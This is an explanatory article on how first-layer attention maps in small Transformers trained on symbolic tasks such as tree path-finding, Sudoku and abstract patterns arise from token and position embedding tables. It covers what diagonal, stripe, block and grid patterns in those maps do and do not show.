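# Attention patterns in the first layers of small Transformers trained on symbolic tasks

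## What is an attention map, and why study it in small models?

A Transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts something about it, usually the next symbol. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and large language models have built on it since. Its central operation is attention, which lets each position in the sequence draw information from other positions. For each input, each attention unit, or head, computes a table of weights called an attention map, which shows how strongly each position draws on each of the others. Drawn as a heat map, it is one of the few parts of a neural network that a person can seem to understand at a glance.

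In small Transformers trained on puzzles, graphs and arithmetic, the first layer's attention maps often show regular patterns, such as diagonals, stripes, blocks or grids. These patterns can suggest an explanation of what the model is doing, but testing that explanation is harder than proposing it.

### From tokens to a map

The model receives its input as tokens, the units of its vocabulary. A token can be a piece of a word, a digit, a node of a graph or a comma. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 128 numbers learned in training. The attention formula compares vectors but ignores their order in the sequence, so the model adds to each token's vector a second one for its position, called the position embedding. Vaswani and colleagues computed their position vectors from sine and cosine waves. They also tried learning them in training and got nearly identical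 results.

The sum of the two vectors is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back in. In a standard layer the attention heads go first, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) then works on each position separately. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, write the update for position i in layer ℓ as

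xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

where a is the output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP. Only the attention term moves anything between positions. If a prediction at one position depends on a token at another, the information has to pass through some head on the way.

A head derives three vectors from the residual stream at each position, using three learned matrices. The query of position i and the key of position j together settle how much i reads from j. The value of j is what it reads. The weights come from

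A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here Q holds one query per row, K holds one key per row, and each query and key has d entries. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions, calculated by multiplying the query and the key entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the vectors' entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the score before the division has variance d, so vectors of 64 entries would give scores with a standard deviation of 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which would hinder training. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

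A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. The causal mask blocks access to later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. Full attention omits the mask, so every position can attend to every other.

Take the four tokens `3 →7 , 7` from a list of edges in a graph. One edge runs from node 3 to node 7, and after the comma a second edge starts at node 7. Suppose that a head with a causal mask gives these weights:

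| Position that reads | from 1: `3` | from 2: `→7` | from 3: `,` | from 4: `7` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: `3` | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: `→7` | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: `,` | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 4: `7` | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1.00 in every causal model on every input, and its bright cell is uninformative. In the second row, the end of the edge attends mostly to its start. The comma attends mostly to itself. Position 4 puts 0.81 on position 2, the earlier mention of node 7. Scaled scores of 0, 3, 0 and 1 would produce this last row, because their exponentials are 1, 20.1, 1 and 2.7, which add up to 24.8, and 20.1 / 24.8 is 0.81. Exponentiation turns the gap between scores of 3 and 1 into a weight ratio of more than seven, which is why heat maps tend to show sharper contrasts than the scores behind them.

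A heat map replaces the numbers with colours. The upper right triangle is always empty under a causal mask but can fill up under full attention. Because each row must add up to 1, a head's weight has to go somewhere even when no position holds useful information. The top rows of a causal map also look bright because the weight is divided among fewer cells. A head that spreads its weight evenly puts 0.50 on each available cell in row 2 and 0.02 on each in row 50.

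### What counts as a symbolic task

The input in a symbolic task is a sequence of arbitrary symbols, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The answer follows from an exact rule about how the symbols relate to one another, such as whether two of them match, are connected by an edge, or are in the same column.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model to find paths in trees, graphs in which exactly one path joins any two nodes. The input lists the edges, then names a goal and the root. Cut down from their 16 nodes to five, an edge list looks like this:

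`7 →2 , 7 →9 , 3 →7 , 3 →5`

If the goal is 9 and the root is 3, the model has to continue with 7 and then 9. The arrow matters because node 7 has different tokens, with different embeddings, for the start and the end of an edge. The model has to learn that both tokens refer to the same node.

For Sudoku, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer*, used one token per cell, 81 in all, with 0 for an empty cell. The top row of a board might enter as

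`5 3 0 0 7 0 0 0 0`

and 72 more digits follow. Their model has full attention and passes the board through the same attention block again and again, 32 times in training. With about 211,000 parameters it completed 99.5% of the test boards in a collection whose hardest puzzles have only 17 given digits.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, encode the same puzzle differently. Each of their 729 placement tokens stands for a row, a column and a digit, as in `R1C1=5`, and a causal model writes the solution one placement at a time. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 unseen puzzles. This encoding changes what an attention map can look like, because the distance between two cells of the same column differs from puzzle to puzzle, whereas with one token per cell it is always a multiple of nine positions.

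It also helps to check what a published picture shows. Kniazev and Fijalkow took the attention weights from a single position, the marker that ends the list of clues, averaged them over puzzles and laid them out as a 9-by-9 board. A bright block in their picture is a region of the board. In a raw 81-by-81 map, it would be a run of neighbouring tokens attending to another run.

The third example is an abstract pattern. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used inputs of five tokens, such as

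`tok13 tok49 tok49 tok7 tok22`

The first three tokens are an example of the pattern ABB, so the correct sixth token is `tok22`. If the third token had been `tok13`, the pattern would have been ABA and the answer `tok7`. Li and Webb drew new tokens for every prompt, so in their basic version of the task a token's identity carries no information about the rule.

### Why researchers start with toys

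Anyone inspecting an attention map from a language model has to guess what the head should attend to. A symbolic task leaves much less to guess. A blank Sudoku cell depends directly on the 20 other cells in its row, column and box. In a graph, the end of an edge goes with the start of the same edge. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) could compare the learned attention pattern with the correct one because its two tasks, a linear map and a cellular automaton (a row of cells that all update by one fixed rule), determine the correct pattern. Knowing a correct algorithm gives researchers a definite hypothesis to start from, though it doesn't prove that the model uses that algorithm.

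Researchers can also generate exactly the inputs they need, in any quantity. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a model on 150,000 random trees and tested it on 15,000 new ones, where it got the entire path right 99.7% of the time. The training set was a small fraction of all possible trees, so memorising it would not have been enough. Li and Webb built pairs of prompts in which the rule differs but the third token is the same, so that token's identity cannot explain any difference they found at that position. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) uses worlds small enough to test every possible input. Control over the data also helps researchers find out when a model acquires an ability. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trains small models on eight algorithmic tasks at three levels of difficulty and uses frequent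 checkpoints to date each ability.

Small models are also easier to inspect. The path-finding model has six layers with one head each, so a person can look at all six of its maps for a given input, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers. Vocabulary size matters at least as much as depth. A table can show how a first-layer head scores every token against every other, but Elhage and colleagues point out that with a vocabulary of about 50,000, such a table has some 2.5 billion entries. The two-digit addition task in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) needs only 13 tokens, so its table has 169. Researchers use "small" loosely, though. Li and Webb used the dimensions of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, 144 heads and roughly 90 million parameters, several hundred times the size of the Sudoku model of Yang and colleagues.

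Test scores can't replace this kind of inspection. Liang and Pan (2026) point out in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* that accuracy alone does not distinguish real multi-step computation from a shortcut. For example, in one version of Li and Webb's task, every training token appeared in only one role, always as A or always as B. The models got near-perfect scores on ordinary test prompts. When Li and Webb swapped the roles, the models with a vocabulary of 100 failed because they had learned which tokens go where instead of learning the rule.

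Results from such controlled settings may not hold for other models. Brinkmann and colleagues say that their findings are specific to their model and that it is unclear whether language models solve such problems in a similar way. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025) describes simple, readable circuits in models that learn to sort by swapping neighbours, but gives the same caution because it covers only models with one or two layers and a single head per layer. A toy model can show that a mechanism is possible and that ordinary training produces it, but other evidence is needed to show how common the mechanism is elsewhere.

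### Where a head looks and what it copies

So far the value vectors have hardly come into it, and the attention map leaves them out entirely. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the output of a head at position i is

h(x)ᵢ = W_O W_V Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

The weights Aᵢⱼ form row i of the map, and the query and key matrices (the QK circuit) produce them. The matrices W_V and W_O (the OV circuit) determine what the head takes from a position and what it then writes into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that the two circuits can be studied separately. They imagine running a model once to record all its attention maps, then running it again with those maps held fixed. If the model has only attention layers, and normalisation is ignored, as it is in their analysis, the rest of the computation is linear.

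An attention map does not show whether a head copies what it attends to. Heads often do, at least roughly. By the measure that Elhage and colleagues used, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer language model were mainly copying. But in the Sudoku model of Kniazev and Fijalkow, some heads in the middle layers concentrate on one box of the board, lower the scores of the digits already in it, and raise the scores of the missing digits. A head that copied the digits in the box forward could have the same attention map.

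The first layer is the easiest place to work out what information a head could have retrieved, because each position in the residual stream holds only a token embedding and a position embedding. The weights determine how much each embedding contributes to the attention scores. In later layers, the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier layers, so, as Kniazev and Fijalkow note, attending to a cell's position no longer means reading the raw token.

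A bright cell in an attention map shows that position i attends to position j, but not what information it retrieves or whether the model uses it. In the four-token example, the weight of 0.81 describes only one head's arithmetic. We would need further evidence to show that the identity of node 7 reached position 4, and that the final answer depended on it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) therefore treats attention maps as correlational evidence, a good source of hypotheses that still need tests such as ablation.

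Two models can both add correctly and still have very different attention maps. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* compares two such models. In one, trained to keep its attention sparse, each digit of the answer attends in the first layer to the input digits that are summed to produce it, as in column addition. The other model spreads its attention widely over the input, and its map shows no such procedure.

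## How do the weights of the first layer produce its attention map?

The first layer's input at position i is the token embedding eᵢ plus the position embedding pᵢ. Both come from tables that are fixed after training, so every attention score in the first layer is a product of known vectors and matrices.

The score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, so let W stand for W_QᵀW_K. Position i then scores position j at

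sᵢⱼ = (eᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ W (eⱼ + pⱼ) / √d

and multiplying out the brackets gives

√d · sᵢⱼ = eᵢᵀWeⱼ + eᵢᵀWpⱼ + pᵢᵀWeⱼ + pᵢᵀWpⱼ

This form ignores biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most models apply before attention.

### Four tables of scores

Each of the four terms depends on only two variables, so a table can hold all its possible values. V is the vocabulary size, and L is the number of positions.

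| Term | Size of table | Example of a rule it can express |
|---|---|---|
| token–token, eᵢᵀWeⱼ | V × V | a node attends to other mentions of the same node |
| token–position, eᵢᵀWpⱼ | V × L | a question mark attends to position 1 |
| position–token, pᵢᵀWeⱼ | L × V | the last position attends to commas |
| position–position, pᵢᵀWpⱼ | L × L | each position attends to the one before it |

The token–token table is EWEᵀ, where the rows of E are the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. If the rows of P are the position embeddings, the other three tables are EWPᵀ, PWEᵀ and PWPᵀ. All four can be computed without running the model. A Sudoku board can be encoded with ten symbols and 81 positions, so the tables contain 100 + 810 + 810 + 6,561 = 8,281 numbers per head, which determine the score between any two cells on every possible board.

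The position–position table can pick out the previous position even though each embedding encodes an absolute position. Elhage and colleagues explain this with sine and cosine waves. If two entries of the embedding of position j are cos(ωj) and sin(ωj), moving k places along the sequence rotates this pair by the angle kω, and W can contain that rotation. The contribution to the score becomes cos(ω(i − j − k)), which peaks at j = i − k for every i. A single wave also peaks at other distances, but adding waves of several frequencies can make one peak higher than the others.

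Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used tables like these to explain complete models. They trained 151 models, each with one layer, one head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They folded the average position embedding into the token table and put the deviations from that average in a separate position table. In the token table, scores barely depended on the query and rose by about 1.24 for each step up in the key's value, so the head puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a 41 as on a 40. Entries in the position table averaged 0.31, and setting them all to zero left accuracy at about 99.9%. A list of 64 numbers, one per key token, describes these attention maps almost completely.

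The same exercise works on a language model, though the tables are far larger. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, carried it out for the first layer of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 adds a bias to each query, and this gives the expansion two more terms: one depends only on the key token, the other only on the key position. They attract attention to certain tokens or places whatever the query is. (A bias on the keys adds the same amount to every score in a row, so the softmax cancels it.)

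For the query token "iens", one head's token–token table gave its highest scores, out of 50,257 candidates, to "sap" (with a space in front) and "Al", the beginnings of "sapiens" and "Aliens". Another head tended to score tokens highest against themselves. In both heads the position terms favoured nearby tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues subtracted one term at a time from the scores, removing the token–position or position–token term changed the attention weights little in these two heads. Predictions from the position terms matched attention on real text for the head that completes words but not for the head that matches identical tokens. They attributed the mismatch to that head's token–token scores, which ranged from about −47 to 127 and outweighed its position scores.

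### Tables for the output

What a head writes also splits into parts. Let W_OV stand for W_O W_V. When a head attends to position j, it adds

Aᵢⱼ (W_OV eⱼ + W_OV pⱼ)

to the residual stream at position i. That makes one fixed vector for each token and one for each position, and the attention weight only scales them.

In a one-layer model without an MLP, these vectors go straight to the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The product W_U W_OV Eᵀ is another V × V table, which gives the effect of attending to any token on the logit of every token. In Gross and colleagues' models, this table is close to a copying rule. The entry for a number's effect on its own logit was on average about 22 higher than the others, and it was the largest in its row for all numbers above roughly 6. The exceptions matter only when all four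 inputs are that small, which happens about once in ten thousand sequences.

Gross and colleagues could then prove a minimum accuracy without trying all 16.8 million inputs. A proof that handled the score table, the output table and the direct path from the last token separately guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average, with about four million times fewer operations than brute force. Proofs that compressed the tables further guaranteed only about 70% or less, because they had to assume that all the small entries without visible structure would combine in the worst possible way.

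In a deeper model, the vectors W_OV eⱼ and W_OV pⱼ are just as easy to compute but harder to interpret, because their effect depends on how later layers use them.

### An invented example

Suppose each item in a list has the form part, connector, part, separator. One part is of type X and the other is of type Y, in either order. The numbers here are invented, but the layout follows the input to maze-solving models. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that first-layer heads in these models attend one or three tokens back from the separator.

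The separator can read from 12 places. One head's position–position table gives a score of 3 to the places one and three back and 0 to the ten others. The separator's row in the token–token table adds 2 for type X and subtracts 2 for type Y. To keep the sum short, assume that the ten other places contain neither type and that all scores already include the division by √d. If the X is one back and the Y three back, the result is:

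| Place | Position score | Token score | Total | e to the total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one back (X) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.92 |
| three back (Y) | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.02 |
| each of the ten others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.006 |

If the item came in the other order, the weight of 0.92 would move with the X to the place three back. Both tables are necessary. The position scores alone would give X and Y 0.40 each, so the head would write an equal mix of the two. The token scores alone would give the X in the right item 0.42, but any X elsewhere in the list would get the same weight.

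This head loses almost all the information about Y. A second head with the same position scores but the opposite type preference would put 0.92 of its attention on the Y and 0.02 on the X. Since the heads' outputs add up in the residual stream, the separator's position would then hold information about both X and Y. If the two heads write in different directions, a later layer can separate the two.

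### Where the tables stop being exact

In a real list, the ten other places would include parts of earlier items. If five of them held an X and five a Y, the weight on the correct X would fall from 0.92 to 0.79, although its score would still be 5. The weights in a row sum to 1, so each one depends on all the scores in that row and can't be read from a single entry in the tables. However, the tables determine the ratio between any two weights in a row. For example, the X one back gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of the Y three back, whatever else is in the list.

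Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. W and the biases can absorb everything except the division, so each of the four terms carries a factor 1/(σᵢσⱼ), where σᵢ is the standard deviation of eᵢ + pᵢ. Because σ depends on both token and position, an entry in the token–token table no longer has the same value at every pair of positions. Without biases, σᵢ scales all the scores in a row equally and only sharpens or flattens their contrasts, but σⱼ differs from key to key and can change which key gets the most attention.

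This coupling can matter in GPT-2, where the position embeddings have nearly constant variance except at the two ends of the context window. The variance is exceptionally large at the first position, so the score there is divided by a large number. The score would otherwise be negative, and the division brings it close to zero, which raises it relative to keys with clearly negative scores. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this is how the model gives extra attention to the first token. In some other models the coupling hardly matters. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) measured what a first-layer head writes after layer normalisation. The sum of a token vector and a position vector accounted for almost all of it, and the interaction between token and position made up less than 0.002% of the variance.

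Rotary position encoding, which is common in recent language models, changes the tables themselves. It adds no position vector to the residual stream. Instead it rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, and the numerator of the score becomes

eᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(j − i) W_K eⱼ

where R(j − i) is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions. The four tables give way to one token–token table for each distance. With 13 tokens and 20 possible distances, that makes 3,380 entries, still few enough to inspect.

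### Do one-layer models reduce to skip-trigrams?

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues argued from the score and output tables that a one-layer attention-only model is an ensemble of bigrams ("B now, so C next") and skip-trigrams ("A earlier, B now, so C next"). The score table shows how strongly B attends to A, and the output table shows how much attending to A raises the logit of C. On this account, a researcher can read the model's rules from its weights without running it.

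As a mathematical claim, that is false. A counterexample uses strings that start with A or B, continue with C or D, and then always have a Q. The fourth token is T after `A C Q` and `B D Q`, and F after `A D Q` and `B C Q`. A set of skip-trigrams gives each earlier token a fixed number of points towards T, and the points add up. A positive total predicts T, and a negative total predicts F. Any bigram for Q contributes the same amount every time, so we can count half of it towards each of the two earlier tokens. To predict T correctly, A + C and B + D must both be positive, so the sum of all four must be positive. To predict F correctly, A + D and B + C must both be negative, which makes the same sum negative, so no assignment of points can predict all four strings correctly.

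Two attention heads can solve the task. If B is present, one head attends almost entirely to B and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the second token and writes T for C and F for D. If A is present, the other head attends to A and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the second token and writes F for C and T for D. This works because attention to one token takes weight away from another, so a token with no output of its own can keep a head from writing anything.

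Elhage and colleagues had noted in passing that the softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the available tokens. Their skip-trigrams can therefore be read as units that were always meant to compete for attention, and the counterexample as a case of such competition. This reading seems fair, and the tables still contain everything needed to compute the output. But it loses much of the original claim's appeal, because an entry no longer has a meaning on its own. Someone who saw that B gets a high score and leads to no output might dismiss it as irrelevant, even though it determines whether the head does anything. How often this matters in a trained model depends on which tokens occur together in its inputs, which the weights alone don't show.

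A single head is also less flexible than a free list of skip-trigrams. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Because one table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the other links it to "mind" and "bay", the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) treats this as a limit of any attention that scores tokens in pairs, and proposes a variant that can score three tokens together.

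### Why later layers are harder

Even in a model without an MLP, the query and key sides of a second-layer score are each a sum of nine parts: the original embeddings and the outputs of the eight first-layer heads. Multiplying the two sums gives 81 terms, and only the one that pairs embeddings with embeddings splits into the four tables. The other 80 depend on where the first-layer heads attend, which changes with the input.

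*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from an "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and wrote information about Zambia at the "a". A later head, in the middle layers, then attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to that otherwise unrelated "a". A table of token pairs could not have predicted this, because the attention depended on what the first head had written. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on the "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

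Anthropic's interpretability team spent part of 2025 looking for a substitute for such tables. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called the question of why models attend where they do the core remaining problem in understanding attention. Their approach, QK diagonalization, learns a set of query features and a set of key features and lets each query feature interact with only one key feature. Summing the resulting scores and applying the softmax should reproduce the head's attention map. In results the paper presents as preliminary, the simplest version did not reproduce the map faithfully with a reasonable number of active features, and nearly all of the reconstruction came from about a thousand features related to induction.

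*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses an expansion much closer to the first-layer one. In place of embeddings, it uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a few active features out of a large set. The attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the query position and one from the key position, plus terms for biases and for what the autoencoder misses. Sorting the pairs by size shows which ones contributed most to the score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) splits the same sum into two parts: a table of feature pairs, computed from the weights alone, and the activation strengths that multiply its entries. In the first layer every token and position embedding enters at full strength, so apart from normalisation there are no such multipliers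 to measure.

Kamath and colleagues tested their explanations by intervening on the features. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The expansion suggested that the relevant heads attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", only in the score calculation of these heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". In another test, which asked whether a banana is yellow, replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side of a few heads changed the model's answer from yes to no.

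These interventions are better evidence than a plausible list of feature pairs, but the method has limits. It breaks down attention scores, whereas attention weights also depend on the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues still had to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. In a multiple-choice example, they could not fully trace how the model recognised the correct answer because the autoencoder's errors hid some of the inputs from other positions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, say the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Their method splits the joint query-key space into interpretable low-dimensional parts, and scores are high where a query and a key align within one of those parts.

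## What do diagonals, stripes, blocks and grids in the map mean?

When a first-layer head follows a simple rule, we can predict its attention map. The rule is a condition on a query position i and a key position j, such as "j is one place before i" or "j is in the same row of the board as i". The bright cells are the pairs that meet the condition. If n keys in a row of the map meet the condition, and their scores are equal and far above the rest, each gets a weight of about 1/n. Inferring the rule from the map is harder, because different rules can produce the same map.

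### Diagonals, stripes and blocks

If each position i attends to position j = i − Δ, the map shows a diagonal Δ places below the main one. *WavePrune* (2026) calls a head slash-dominant if it gives the position Δ places back a weight of at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − η of the rows that have such a position. A map of n positions has n − Δ such rows. With n = 100, Δ = 1, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the weight must be at least 0.9 in at least 95 of the 99 rows.

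Such a diagonal shows which positions a head attends to, but hardly anything about the content at those positions. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied these heads in three language models with rotary position encoding. Before the rotation, the queries of different tokens were nearly identical, and so were the keys. The attention score therefore depends almost entirely on the distance between two positions, as a sum of cosine waves that peaks at one distance. The diagonals remained when the researchers gave the models random prompts.

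*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) analyses a head with only one wave, whose score C·cos(g(i − k − j)) is highest at the correct position, j = i − k. A position n places away from the correct one scores C(1 − cos(gn)) lower. For g = 1 and C = 50, a position six places away scores about 2 points lower, and one 44 places away scores less than 0.01 lower, so it gets practically the same weight as the correct position.

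The position code alone can produce evenly spaced parallel diagonals. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, found them in language models where one pair of rotating vector entries dominated the score. A pair that turns by θ per position returns to its starting angle after 2π/θ positions, which sets the spacing between diagonals. They confirmed this relationship by changing which pair dominated and by changing the base that determines all the rotation speeds.

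A vertical stripe appears when many queries attend to the same key. In the same analysis, stripes form only when queries stay similar along the sequence and the dominant pair rotates slowly, so that the queries keep matching the key as their distance from it grows. Every cell of a vertical stripe can have a weight close to 1, but the cells of a horizontal stripe share one row's total, so a long horizontal stripe may be too faint to see on a heat map.

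Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, catalogued these shapes in translation models, using the maps of 96 heads for a small sample of sentences. Simple diagonals were especially common in the first layer. About two thirds of the heads had short vertical bars along the diagonal, where a run of neighbouring tokens all attended to one position, often a punctuation mark or conjunction. One or two heads typically attended to every copy of the current token, and about a fifth had no pattern they could identify. The 2026 work adds an explanation of how rotary encoding produces some of these shapes.

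Blocks appear when every position attends to all members of its own group and each group occupies consecutive positions. The map then has one square block per group on the main diagonal. If a group's members are scattered, the bright cells are scattered too, but sorting the positions by group would turn them back into blocks. The pattern therefore depends on the order of positions in the input as well as on the rule for which positions attend to each other.

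### When one set of positions reads another

If every position in a set S attends to every position in a set T, the bright cells are all the pairs with a query from S and a key from T, written S × T. These cells form a rectangle if S and T are both unbroken runs, and a grid if both are regularly spaced.

The edge list from earlier, `7 →2 , 7 →9 , 3 →7 , 3 →5`, has 11 tokens. Edges start at positions 1, 4, 7 and 10 and end at positions 2, 5, 8 and 11. Here are the maps of two rules under full attention, with `#` for a bright cell:

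```
      every end reads          every end reads
      every start              its own start

 7    . . . . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . . . . .
→2    # . . # . . # . . # .    # . . . . . . . . . .
 ,    . . . . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . . . . .
 7    . . . . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . . . . .
→9    # . . # . . # . . # .    . . . # . . . . . . .
 ,    . . . . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . . . . .
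 3    . . . . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . . . . .
→7    # . . # . . # . . # .    . . . . . . # . . . .
 ,    . . . . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . . . . .
 3    . . . . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . . . . .
→5    # . . # . . # . . # .    . . . . . . . . . # .
```

In the right-hand map, the head connects the two ends of an edge, although the grid on the left is more striking. All four bright rows of the grid are the same, so the head writes the same vector at all four positions, which is W_OV times the average of the inputs at the four starts. Position 8, which holds `→7`, receives a blend of 7, 7, 3 and 3, and nothing in the blend marks one of the 3s as the start of the edge that ends at position 8. A grid like this shows that the head selects keys by their type or slot, but not that it matched each query with its partner. Some heads in maze-solving models also select by type, preferring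 cells of one checkerboard colour.

A grid requires an interaction between query and key, but only between their types. For example, a score of uᵢvⱼ produces a grid if uᵢ is 1 for ends and 0 for everything else, and vⱼ is 4 for starts and 0 for everything else. Each end then gives 0.24 of its attention to each of the four starts, while every other position spreads its attention evenly, at 0.09 per cell. If the score were instead a sum f(i) + g(j), the softmax would cancel f(i), so all rows would be identical and the map would have full-length vertical stripes.

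Real grids are seldom this uniform. For example, an end may put 0.40 on its own start and 0.20 on each of the other three, a preference for its partner that a coarse colour scale may hide. Under full attention, subtracting the average of all the rows in S from each row removes the part due to type and leaves any preference for particular partners. Rows are harder to compare under a causal mask, because the first end can attend to only one start and the last can attend to four. Even a pure type rule then gives each visible start a weight close to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 on successive rows.

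The argument also assumes a map from a single input. A head that matches perfectly would attend from each node to earlier mentions of the same node. In the example, position 4 would attend to position 1, position 8 to positions 1 and 4, and position 10 to position 7. These cells have no regular spacing, and they move when the list changes. Over thousands of random lists, however, almost every pair of node slots contains a match occasionally, so the average map shows a faint grid. Published maps are often averages, so the first check on a grid is whether it also appears for individual inputs.

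Automatic measures of shape can miss grids. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) mark every cell above a threshold as bright and calculate the share of bright cells that have a bright neighbour in a given direction. (Their formulas for the vertical and horizontal scores seem to be swapped, since the "vertical" one compares neighbouring keys in the same row.) A solid block scores high in every direction. The grid above would score zero in all of them because its bright cells never touch. The right-hand map would also score zero, although all its bright cells lie on one diagonal.

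### Grids that come from the input format

An edge list repeats every three tokens (start, end, comma), and this alone can produce a grid in the map. Suppose the embeddings of all starts share a component, as do those of all ends and all commas. The part of the score for positions i and j that depends only on these shared components stays the same when either position shifts by 3, so it forms a 3-by-3 tile that repeats across the map.

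The evenly spaced lines at the commas can appear without training. Every comma is the same token, so a given query has the same token–token score with each one. A model with random weights shows these lines faintly, unless the position scores hide them. A grid that follows the separators is therefore weak evidence of a learned procedure.

Rotary encoding changes this a little because the score then also depends on the distance between the query and key. Moving only the query by three places can therefore change the score, but moving both by three places leaves it the same, so the pattern repeats along the diagonals. The full grid returns if the dominant pair of entries rotates slowly or completes a whole number of turns every three positions. The "seasonal" maps in *Why Attention Patterns Exist* arise from periodic input combined with the period of a dominant pair.

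Symbols that get little attention can also form a regular pattern. In the last layer of Qwen3-8B, a language model much larger than the ones discussed here, Nguyen and colleagues found that formatting symbols such as `=>` got much less attention than content words and left gaps in the maps. If such symbols are evenly spaced, the gaps divide the map into even strips.

One can test whether a grid comes from the format or the content by shuffling the content and keeping the format fixed. A grid that comes from the format will not move.

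### The Sudoku board, cell by cell

Sudoku also has a period of nine tokens when each cell is one token, because each row has nine cells. If the cells are numbered 0 to 80 from left to right and top to bottom, cell n is in row ⌊n/9⌋ and column n mod 9, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and rows and columns are counted from zero. The digits don't repeat every nine tokens and nothing marks the end of a row, so a model that attends by row or column has to learn the width of the board.

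Each of the three Sudoku relations forms a different pattern in the map. The last column of the table lists the keys for cell 40, in the centre of the board.

| Rule | Condition on i and j | Picture in the 81-by-81 map | Keys for cell 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| same row | ⌊i/9⌋ = ⌊j/9⌋ | nine 9-by-9 blocks on the main diagonal | 36 to 44 |
| same column | i − j is a multiple of 9 | 17 diagonals, nine places apart | 4, 13, 22, 31, 40, 49, 58, 67, 76 |
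| same box | same group of three rows and same group of three columns | 3-by-3 squares, repeated every nine places | 30–32, 39–41, 48–50 |

When cells attend to their own row, cells 0 to 8 attend to cells 0 to 8 and form the first block, cells 9 to 17 form the second, and so on.

The cells of column 0 are numbered 0, 9, 18 and so on up to 72. When each attends to all of them, the bright points in the map form a grid with a spacing of nine. Column 1 gives the same grid, shifted one place down and one to the right. Together, the grids for all nine columns fill the main diagonal and eight diagonals on each side of it, at distances of 9, 18, ..., 72. The outermost diagonals have nine points each.

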